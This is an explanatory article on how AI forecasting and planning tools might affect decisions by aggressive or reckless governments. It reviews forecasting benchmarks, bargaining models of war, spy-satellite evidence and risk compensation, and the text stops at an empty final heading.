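# AI Forecasting and Planning in the Hands of Reckless or Aggressive Actors

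## What can AI forecasting and planning tools do?

AI forecasting and planning tools estimate how likely future events are, interpret information about rivals, or test plans before anyone acts on them. Most recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments can use them to notice a crisis early or drop a plan that would end badly, but also to time an attack for when a neighbour is weakest.

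Suppose a government wants an island that its neighbour holds, and asks an AI system whether a landing would succeed. The system gives a 70% chance of success. That estimate depends on whether the neighbour's ally would send ships, how many of the neighbour's missile batteries work this month, and whether landing on two beaches would go better than landing on one. Answering these questions takes different tools, and the evidence that they work varies a great deal.

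### Forecasts, intelligence analysis and simulated plans

A probability forecaster takes a precise question about a future event ("Will the ally's navy enter the strait within 30 days of a landing?") and the evidence it can retrieve, and outputs a probability between 0 and 1. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news independently, each choosing its next query based on the last result, and each produces its own probability. A supervisor agent then looks for points on which they disagree, searches further to settle them, and issues a combined forecast. The system applies a statistical correction to this forecast to produce the final probability.

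Such forecasts are cheap. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows the field, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used 212 sources and put the chance at 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right, but at that price a planning staff could ask hundreds of variants of its landing question in an afternoon.

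An intelligence-analysis tool works mostly on the present. It takes in satellite images, intercepted messages, shipping records and agents' reports, and produces labelled objects, translations, summaries or assessments, such as that four of a neighbouring country's six batteries have moved since Tuesday. Official studies have examined such tools as a source of warning. The tools' typical errors are miscounting and treating a planted document as genuine, and these errors carry over into any forecast that uses their output as evidence.

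A plan simulator takes in a plan, a description of both sides' forces, and rules for how each side responds. It runs the plan many times with different chance events and reports the range of results. For example, a landing might succeed in 700 of 1,000 runs, with losses recorded for each run. That 70% is the success rate under the simulator's assumptions, whereas a forecaster's 70% is an estimate of the chance of success in the real world. If the rules assume that an ally stays out of the war, more runs won't show what would happen if it joined. In some recent war games, language models play the leaders, which replaces fixed rules with the models' estimates of how leaders behave.

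### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score measures the error on each question as the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

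Say one analyst puts 80% on the ally sending ships, another puts 60%, and the ships come. The analyst at 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the analyst at 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the ships stayed in port, the order would have flipped:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the true chance was 60%, the forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.24. Even a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is better than the overconfident forecast's. Forecasters therefore do best under this rule when they report what they believe.

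Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A government choosing a date for a landing needs forecasts that distinguish good days from bad ones.

Language models vary in calibration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested them on 1,367 events and found that the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 5 percentage points or less for strong models and 6 to 20 points for weaker ones. Alur's team at Bridgewater found that models give forecasts too close to 50%. A model may say 60%, for example, when the true chance is 85%. Their correction pushes forecasts away from 50%. One way to do this is to square the odds, which turns 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9). Results on past questions justify such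 a correction, but applying it to an invasion with no close precedent would assume that invasions behave like the questions in the test set. Reading the system's reasoning is a poor safeguard because fluent explanations can mask bad calibration, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns.

### How good AI forecasting is in late 2026

The human benchmark for AI forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. The experts did barely better than chance (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Tetlock later identified a small group of people who consistently forecast well, and called them superforecasters.

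The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs *ForecastBench*, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). All its questions are about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. A new set comes out every two weeks. "Dataset" questions apply a template to public records and look ahead between 7 days and 10 years. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet or vote on events. In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and the leading models did about as well as ordinary members of the public.

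The gap then closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters still 0.017 Brier points ahead and extrapolated parity to November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. By October, Harford had reported scores on an index where 50 is coin-flip guessing and 100 is perfect foresight. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI 68.8,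 ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61, all closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the parity finding. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but its objections have substance. Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. In randomised trials, teams of forecasters beat individuals. The institute concedes that its statistical method for linking the 2024 scores to the present grows less reliable with time, and it scheduled a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

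The other objection is that entrants on market questions can copy the market's price, which they can see and which is already a decent forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), recomputed the scores of 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price itself. None demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters could see the price too, so copying does not obviously favor the AI systems in the comparison. But it does change what parity means, because much of everyone's score comes from the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the top systems, scored 68.1 on market questions with the price in the prompt and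 51.5 without it.

A government planning a secret landing has no public market price to consult, so a test of what a forecasting system adds to the market's forecast is better evidence for its purposes. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but a blend of the two was more accurate than the market alone, because the system had picked up something the bettors had missed.

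Newer results come from Metaculus, a forecasting site that avoids the stale human baseline by giving professionals and automated bots the same new questions. On its logarithmic scale, a forecast of 60% scores about 18 points more than a forecast of 50% if the event happens. The professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 that summer, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually still beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup, including first. De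 Neufville works with Preseen and likens such contests to exhibition matches.

On short-range public questions, the best AI systems and the best people are too close in accuracy to rank. The skill is also spreading to general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these models trail specialised AI forecasters by only about six months.

### Why the skill may not carry over to war

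Interest-rate decisions and elections happen often enough to expose a bad forecaster, but invasions of islands are too rare. If a system gave each of ten similar attacks a 90% chance of success when the true chance was 70%, nine or more would still succeed about 15% of the time, making the forecasts look accurate, and history seldom offers even ten similar attacks. The benchmarks help little. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers lean toward the shortest horizons. By Dominus's count, about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, which means the crowd was already nearly certain of the answers.

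"Would an attack succeed?" is also a conditional question, because it is about what follows if the government acts. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the researchers Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. Governments tend to attack when they expect to win, so a planner can learn little from the success rate of past attacks about the ones that more cautious governments called off. To measure the problem, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the whole range of outcomes, which they can't do with a real war.

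Secrecy also limits forecasts. Whether an ally sends ships may depend on a choice that three or four people have made and hidden, or have not made yet. No search of the news will find that choice, and the other side has good reason to plant false signs. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the one study of an unfolding war, gave models only what was public at each of 11 moments in the opening days of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The models handled economics and logistics more reliably than politics among many actors, which fits this limit. They also expected rapid containment at first, and predicted a longer, wider war only as events contradicted that forecast. The study covers a single war over little more than a week, but a government tempted to attack would have welcomed the mistaken early forecast.

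Yes-or-no scoring at a single threshold can also miss errors in forecasts of extreme outcomes. In a test on epidemic forecasts, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models were better at detecting growth but too confident that it would continue, so they set the top of their range too high in the common cases where growth stayed moderate. Conventional scoring of the same forecasts made those models look better than weaker ones. Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of an event that has no precedent. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

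*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, however, treats forecasting whether two countries will go to war within a year as well within the proven range of these systems. De Neufville argues that an AI is fast enough to base nearly every step of a forecast on historical frequencies, where a person short of time would have to guess. Much of the landing question does break down into ordinary parts such as weather, fuel and shipping. The skill probably carries over to those parts and weakens where the answer depends on what a few leaders will decide, and a 70% forecast alone does not show how much it rests on each.

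### Aggressors, gamblers and the attacks they consider

The effect of an accurate forecast depends on who uses it. An aggressive actor wants gains it can get only by force or coercion. In 1990, Iraq's government wanted Kuwait's oil and an end to its debts to Kuwait, and it invaded when it could not get them by agreement. A reckless actor accepts a chance of catastrophe that those exposed to it would refuse. In 1962, the Soviet leadership secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, accepting a risk of nuclear war that few people in Havana, Miami or Moscow would have agreed to. An actor can be one without the other. A cautious aggressor acts only when the odds are good, so an accurate forecast may either deter it or prompt it to act. A reckless actor may go ahead even when the forecast gives a 10% chance of disaster.

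A first strike is an attack that aims to disable a rival before it can act or retaliate. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 to cripple the US Pacific Fleet before it could interfere with Japanese conquests in South-East Asia. Anyone planning such an attack needs to know how much of the rival's force would survive, which a plan simulator could estimate.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Thucydides attributed Sparta's war against Athens in 431 BC to Spartan fear of growing Athenian power. Such a decision depends on forecasts years or decades ahead, and AI systems have almost no track record over that range.

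A pre-emptive attack is driven by a more immediate fear that the other side is about to strike. Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967 are the usual example, although historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack. The decision depends on what the rival is doing at the time, so an error by an intelligence-analysis tool could start a war that neither side had planned. A pre-emptive attack can also be a first strike, as Israel's was when it destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

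## Does better information prevent war?

When one government seizes an island from another, both lose ships, soldiers and trade. If they had foreseen the result, they could have agreed to it beforehand and avoided the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, developed this puzzle into what is now the standard model of why wars happen. In the model, some wars begin because of a wrong estimate of who would win, and better forecasts could prevent those, but others can begin even when both sides estimate the odds correctly.

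### Why a peaceful settlement should exist

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 0.6 probability of winning, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. On average, A would get 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B would get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war, and this range of splits is called the bargaining range.

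In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' costs of war are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, so the range exists whenever that sum is above zero. If A is stronger, the whole range moves up but its width stays the same. An imbalance of power therefore cannot explain a war by itself, because the weaker side can concede more.

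The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take a sure half of the prize over a coin flip for all of it. Third, the prize can be divided. Fearon defends the third assumption by pointing out that states can pay each other or trade one issue against another. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

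A peaceful outcome in this model can still be harsh. If A knows exactly how much B would concede and can present B with a fait accompli, A's best move is to take 70, and B gives way. An aggressor with perfect information may therefore get by threats what it would otherwise have fought for.

### How errors and secrets lead to war

Now suppose A's generals wrongly put its chance of winning at 0.85. A expects to get 75 from a war, so it demands at least that much. B correctly puts A's chance at 0.6 and won't concede more than 70, so they fight. If both sides instead see and believe an accurate forecast, A's minimum falls back to 50 and they can settle.

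Smaller errors still leave room for a deal. If A believed it had a 75% chance of winning, it would want 65, which B could still accept. A deal becomes impossible only when the two sides' estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points, because the combined cost of war is 20% of the prize. If war cost each side 40, the estimates would have to differ by more than 80 points. Better forecasts of victory therefore matter most when the two sides expect the costs of war to be low.

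The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fearon thought this argument was incomplete. Rational governments know that their rivals hold secrets, so each should distrust its own estimate, and both would gain by pooling what they know. Some theorists went further and called the explanation incoherent. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar defend it, arguing that bargaining models already show how such beliefs lead to war. For example, a state may knowingly accept some risk of war in return for better terms.

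War can happen even when the two sides agree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100 and both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A does not know whether B would lose 10 or 30 by fighting. B would concede up to 70 if it would lose 10, and up to 90 if it would lose 30. A can safely demand 70. But if A thinks there is a 60% chance that B would lose 30, and expects to get 50 from a war, demanding 90 brings A 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average. So A demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war. A plan simulator that predicted every battle correctly would not help here, because A needs a forecast of how much B is willing to suffer.

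A could ask whether B would fight, but B has reason to say yes even if it would not. Fearon shows that, in his model, statements a state can make without any loss to itself do not change the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg." A signal is convincing only if a bluffing state would be unwilling to send it, and the usual examples, such as mobilising troops, themselves make war more likely.

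Russia's war with Japan in 1904 shows the same problem with military strength. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because Russia would have dismissed any boast about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Most European observers shared Russia's view, so a forecaster working from public opinion in 1904 would probably have confirmed the error.

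*War Is in the Error Term* points out that if wars come from what leaders do not know, an outsider can tell which crises will end in war only by being better informed than the leaders. An AI system that reads only the news will seldom be better informed. Better information also does not settle every dispute. In what Fearon calls a commitment problem, both sides agree on the odds of winning, but one of them would break the deal once it grew stronger.

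### Leaders who gain from fighting

Fearon treats each state as if it were one person. He thinks leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear its costs are very important in practice, but he leaves them out of the model. Suppose instead that A's leader gets a private benefit of 25 from fighting, 10 because soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs and 15 because a war silences opponents at home. War is now worth 60 − 10 + 25 = 75 to the leader, who demands 75 even with perfect information. B still refuses to go above 70, so they can't reach a deal.

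If the leader had only escaped the costs of the war, the leader's minimum would have risen from 50 to 60, still leaving a range from 60 to 70. The range disappears only when the private benefits add up to more than 20, the combined cost of the war to both states.

Private interests can also keep a failing war going. Downs and Rocke (1994) argue in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* that because citizens know much less than their leader about whether a war was a sensible idea, they judge the leader by how it turned out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also encourages what Downs and Rocke call gambling for resurrection, in which a losing leader fights on because stopping would mean losing office.

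Their mechanism depends on what citizens cannot see, so forecasts might weaken it if the public had and trusted them. Voters could then spare a leader who made a reasonable decision but was unlucky, and that leader would have less to fear from making peace. A forecast that only the leader sees would not have this effect.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that leaders may gamble even when nobody lacks information. In its model, a leader needs the support of more than half of some group, and each member is more likely to support the leader the better the country does in the dispute. With 200 members, the formula gives the leader an 8% chance of keeping office if the country gets 40% of what is at stake, 50% if it gets half, and 92% if it gets 60%. A gamble with equal chances of 20% and 60% has the same average result for the country as a certain 40%, but raises the leader's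 chance of keeping office from 8% to about 46%.

Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk, since a habitual gambler would eventually lose the state, though he allowed that Hitler might be an exception. Goemans and Fey reply that leaders need not like risk in general, because the same leader who gambles when facing removal will be cautious when things are going well.

Their example is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. By then Germany's politicians and generals thought the country could not hold out much longer. They feared that a peace without gains would bring revolution or the political reforms they refused to grant. British leaders were ready to extend the vote, so they needed less from the war to stay in power. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the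 submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. The military command went ahead even though it expected the campaign to bring the United States into the war. Less than three months later, President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

A better forecast might have made some difference, because the navy was too optimistic when it promised to weaken Britain enough to force negotiations before American help could arrive. But General Ludendorff, one of the submarine campaign's main advocates, said privately that he did not expect it to bring Britain to its knees. He hoped it would make Britain ready for a "sensible peace." Goemans and Fey picked a case that suits their model, and they acknowledge that this case cannot replace a test on many wars.

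### What better forecasts do to four kinds of actor

The effect of a better forecast therefore depends on why A was inclined to fight. The table applies the earlier numbers to cases where both sides see and believe an accurate forecast. B's aims and costs are the same in every case.

| Actor A | If A's chance of winning is 60% | If A's chance of winning is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed, until it sees the forecast | Peace: A wants at least 50, B concedes up to 70 | Peace: A wants at least 20, B concedes up to 40 |
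| Risk-seeking: the leader loses office unless A gets 80 | War: a 60% chance of keeping office, against none in peace | War: a 30% chance, against none in peace |
| Escapes the costs, with a total private benefit of 25 | War: A wants at least 75, B concedes up to 70 | War: A wants at least 45, B concedes up to 40 |
| Values conquest: victory itself is worth an extra 50 | War: A wants at least 80, B concedes up to 70 | Peace: A wants at least 35, B concedes up to 40 |

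Accurate information reliably turns only the misinformed actor away from war. The leader with a private benefit gets it whether A wins or loses, so the odds of winning don't affect the decision. The risk-seeking leader would fight even with a 5% chance of winning, because peace offers no chance of staying in office. Forecasts could change this leader's decision only by revealing a safer way to stay in office, or by showing that losing a war would bring something worse than removal.

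The actor who values conquest responds most to changes in the odds, whether they rise or fall. With these numbers, A fights whenever its chance of winning is above 40%, so an accurate forecast of 30% deters it. But if A wrongly believes its chance is 30% when it is really 60%, it will settle, and correcting that mistake will start a war.

How many wars better forecasting would prevent therefore depends on how many result from plain misjudgement. The bargaining model cannot provide that number. The closest thing to a historical test is the introduction of spy satellites, which gave some governments far better information about their rivals.

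### The record of spy satellites

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they add that the result holds after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Their summaries of the study give no figure for how much the risk falls, so the effect could be statistically significant but small.

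Their explanation is that satellite surveillance is no secret. A government that masses tanks on a border knows its rival can see them, so it can't count on surprise. A potential attacker's own satellites tend to lead to concessions instead of war, because the target knows about them and can do little to cancel the advantage they give. But when a human spy finds a gap in the enemy's defences, the government is tempted to keep quiet and attack, because the enemy would close the gap if the government used the discovery as a threat.

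Many AI forecasts would be more like the spy's discovery. A prediction that a neighbour's missile batteries will be under repair in the third week of March is most useful while the neighbour does not know about the prediction. The satellite result suggests that information can help prevent war when both sides know about it, but it is weak evidence about forecasts that one side keeps secret.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Few states had spy satellites during most of the period, and most of those that did also had nuclear weapons, which give rivals a separate reason to avoid a major war. Historical work still supports the general idea. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence and allowed the United States to take a less belligerent stance.

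Satellite images of Russia's military build-up did not prevent its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That January, with Russian troops gathered at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that satellites reveal what a state is doing but cannot explain why. They thought President Putin might hesitate because of how large an invasion Russia would need without surprise. He invaded the next month. In a later article for 360info, they noted that Russia had used the visible build-up to press its demands, and that many observers had taken it for a bluff. They conceded that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. The images also did little to correct forecasts of the war's outcome, since most Western analysts, like Putin, expected Russia to win.

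### Why states keep each other guessing

Better information about rivals also gives them a reason to hide more. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, choose how much to arm, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

If A could predict B's level of arms, it would offer just enough to keep B from fighting. B could then secretly arm less, save the money and still get the same offer. If A came to expect this, it would offer less, and B would again have a reason to arm more. No predictable level of arms is stable, so B does best to be unpredictable. Meirowitz and Sartori use this to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. If they are right, AI tools that expose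 one kind of secret will lead governments to create others.

Governments can also create secrets by studying themselves. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) analyses a state that can pay to find out privately how strong it is, for example through a secret exercise, before its rival makes an offer. In the running example, suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 50%, and neither side knows which. War is then worth 30 to B on average, so A offers 30 and B accepts. But if B first runs a secret simulation and learns that its chance is 50%, war is worth 40 to B, so it rejects the offer and fights. If A had seen the same simulation, it could have offered 40 and avoided the war.

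Private knowledge can also prevent war. If A had offered only 25, B would have fought if uninformed, but would have accepted if it knew its chance of winning was 30%, because it would have expected only 20 from war. Taking both effects into account, Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when learning has a moderate cost. If learning costs too much, nobody learns anything and the two sides settle. If it is cheap, the rival expects the state to learn and adjusts its offer, though some risk of war remains. When the cost is moderate, the rival cannot tell whether the state is informed, and may make an informed state an offer suited to an uninformed one, or the reverse.

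AI simulation makes this kind of private learning easier. In the model, the risk of war rises from zero to its peak as learning goes from prohibitively difficult to moderately difficult. If learning becomes even easier, the risk falls, but not back to zero. The model covers one offer between two states, so it can't show where real governments fall in this range. It does show that giving one government a more accurate forecast can make war more likely, even if that government doesn't want conquest.

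### Would AI prediction services make war less likely?

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong applied this literature to AI. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, from a ten-week research project at Stanford, draws on both the satellite study and Meirowitz and Sartori. It argues that prediction is unlikely to reduce private information much, because military strength and the costs of war are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent. It suggests that good prediction tools would make war less likely between a great power that has them and a small power that doesn't, but would change little between two great powers.

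Fearon's model gives some support to the idea that better information prevents war, but small powers can take little comfort from it. A great power that can see exactly how much its neighbour would concede can demand that much and get it. Small powers may also be less able to vary their behaviour to escape prediction, which would make them easier to attack.

The post is more hopeful that AI could make peace easier to reach and maintain. AI could monitor agreements, suggest side payments and help governments renegotiate when conditions change. It could also give defenders earlier warning, though the post cautions that governments advertise defensive uses and hide offensive ones. These uses would make war less attractive by comparison. But governments would have to trust the same predictions, just as A and B must both believe an accurate forecast for it to restore peace between them. The post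 suggests that governments might instead run rival national services and hold on to conflicting results, much as politics divided opinion over pandemic models.

A commenter objected that leaders often gain from a war whether or not they win it. A dictator might start one to suppress dissent, and even defeat could help rally supporters. If an AI system forecast defeat, the dictator might therefore go ahead anyway. The author largely agreed, and replied that much would depend on how widely people could use AI forecasting services and whether they trusted them. Wide use could matter where voters can remove a leader, since a public forecast of the losses would make it harder to win support for a war. Public forecasts matter much less under a dictator who has already imprisoned his opponents.

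## Do leaders gamble more when they trust a precise forecast?

A leader who would not order a landing at a 70% chance of success might order one when a trusted system puts the chance at 90%. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could lead to more disasters, because the leader takes gambles they would have avoided when they were less certain. Economists have argued about a similar effect in road safety for fifty years.

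### Safer cars and riskier driving

Risk compensation means taking more risk because something makes the risk seem smaller or better understood. In the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the energy of a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded that these rules had not reduced road deaths at all, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that drivers took more risks because accidents had become less harmful to them, and that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset the lives saved inside.

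Most later estimates of the effect are smaller. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cites several studies in which seat belts and the federal standards substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no effect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) say most tests found some offsetting behavior, but note that these tests used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers behaved.

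Racing drivers compensated much more for safer cars by taking extra risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safer Formula One cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged, on average, between 1963 and 1973. Racing drivers benefit directly when an extra risk succeeds, so they may be a better guide than commuters to how an aggressive government would behave.

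A forecast helps a leader choose which attacks to make, but unlike a seat belt, which makes a given crash less deadly, it doesn't make any given attack less dangerous. Whether a forecast raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on what the leader would have done without it.

### A leader with a threshold

Suppose a leader gains 1 if a landing succeeds, loses 4 if it ends in catastrophe, and gets 0 by staying home. If the chance of success is q, the landing is worth q − 4(1 − q) = 5q − 4 on average. That is positive only when q is above 80%, so the leader attacks only then.

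Suppose a leader who sees a 70% chance of success never attacks, so the risk of catastrophe is zero. An accurate forecasting tool then moves the estimate to 90% or 50%, equally often. The leader attacks when the estimate is 90%, which is half the time, and one in ten of those attacks ends in catastrophe. The overall risk rises from zero to 5%.

A leader who starts with an 85% estimated chance of success attacks every time, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If an accurate tool moves the estimate to either 95% or 75%, this leader attacks only at 95%, which happens half the time, and the overall risk falls to 2.5%. In general, an accurate tool adds risk when it leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and removes risk when it prevents one.

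Now suppose the tool reports a 90% or 50% chance of success at random when the true chance is always 70%, and the leader believes the forecast. The leader again attacks half the time, but 30% of the attacks end in catastrophe, so the overall risk is 15%, three times as high as with the accurate tool.

| Estimate without the tool | Tool | Leader attacks | Risk of catastrophe | Leader's average result |
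|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | Never | 0% | 0 |
| 70% | Accurate, says 90% or 50% | Half the time | 5% | +0.25 |
| 70% | Knows nothing, says 90% or 50% | Half the time | 15% | −0.25 |
| 85% | None | Always | 15% | +0.25 |
| 85% | Accurate, says 95% or 75% | Half the time | 2.5% | +0.375 |
| 85% | Knows nothing, says 95% or 75% | Half the time | 7.5% | +0.125 |

Even the ignorant tool lowers the risk for the leader who starts at 85%, simply by calling off half the attacks.

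The threshold also depends on how much of the catastrophe the leader would suffer. A leader who escapes most of the costs of war and would lose only 1.5 attacks whenever the chance of success is above 60%. At 70%, this leader attacks and runs a 30% risk of catastrophe. With the accurate tool, which gives either 90% or 50%, the leader would attack only at 90%, and the overall risk would fall to 5%. A leader who would lose only 0.5 attacks at anything above 33%, and so would attack even when the forecast is 50%. The same tool therefore makes a cautious aggressor more likely to attack and a moderately reckless one less likely, but has no effect on the most reckless.

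These figures are for a single decision. If conditions change from month to month, a patient leader can request a new forecast each month. If the tool is the accurate one and the months are independent, the chance of at least one forecast of 90% within four months is about 94%, which brings the cautious leader's risk of catastrophe to about 9%.

### Why the leader gains and others can lose

In the table, the accurate tool always improves the leader's own average result. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally: free information never lowers the expected utility of the person who uses it to decide. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Without the information, the decision-maker has to choose one act for every case. With it, they can choose the best act for each result they might observe, and they can always fall back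 on the act they would have chosen anyway. In symbols:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is what act j contributes to the average payoff through the cases where result k appears. For the leader who starts at 70%, attacking contributes +0.25 through the cases where the tool forecasts 90% and −0.75 through those where it forecasts 50%. Without the tool, the leader's average payoff is −0.5 from attacking and 0 from staying at home. With it, the leader attacks only when the forecast is 90%, and the average payoff is 0.25.

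All these payoffs are the leader's own. Suppose the people living near the island gain nothing from a successful landing and lose 10 in a catastrophe. With the 70% leader, the accurate tool raises the leader's payoff by 0.25 on average but lowers theirs by 0.5. With the 85% leader, it raises the leader's payoff by 0.125 and theirs by 1.25. Good's theorem covers only the leader's payoff, so it doesn't rule out harm to these people.

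The theorem also doesn't protect a leader who trusts a bad tool. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published two related arguments in 1931. In one, as Torsell explains, the bettor's probabilities match how often events really happen, so more evidence never reduces the bettor's actual gains. In the other, the probabilities are only the bettor's own beliefs, so the argument covers only the gains the bettor expects. A leader who believes the ignorant tool expects to gain 0.25 but loses 0.25.

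In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the theorem as a universal claim, calling its conclusion "clearly false", and examines the assumptions behind its proof. One is that looking at the evidence does not change the events on which success depends. This assumption often fails between rival states. In the bargaining model of Gibilisco and colleagues, for example, a rival changes its offer when it expects a state to have studied its own strength.

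### What numbers do to officials

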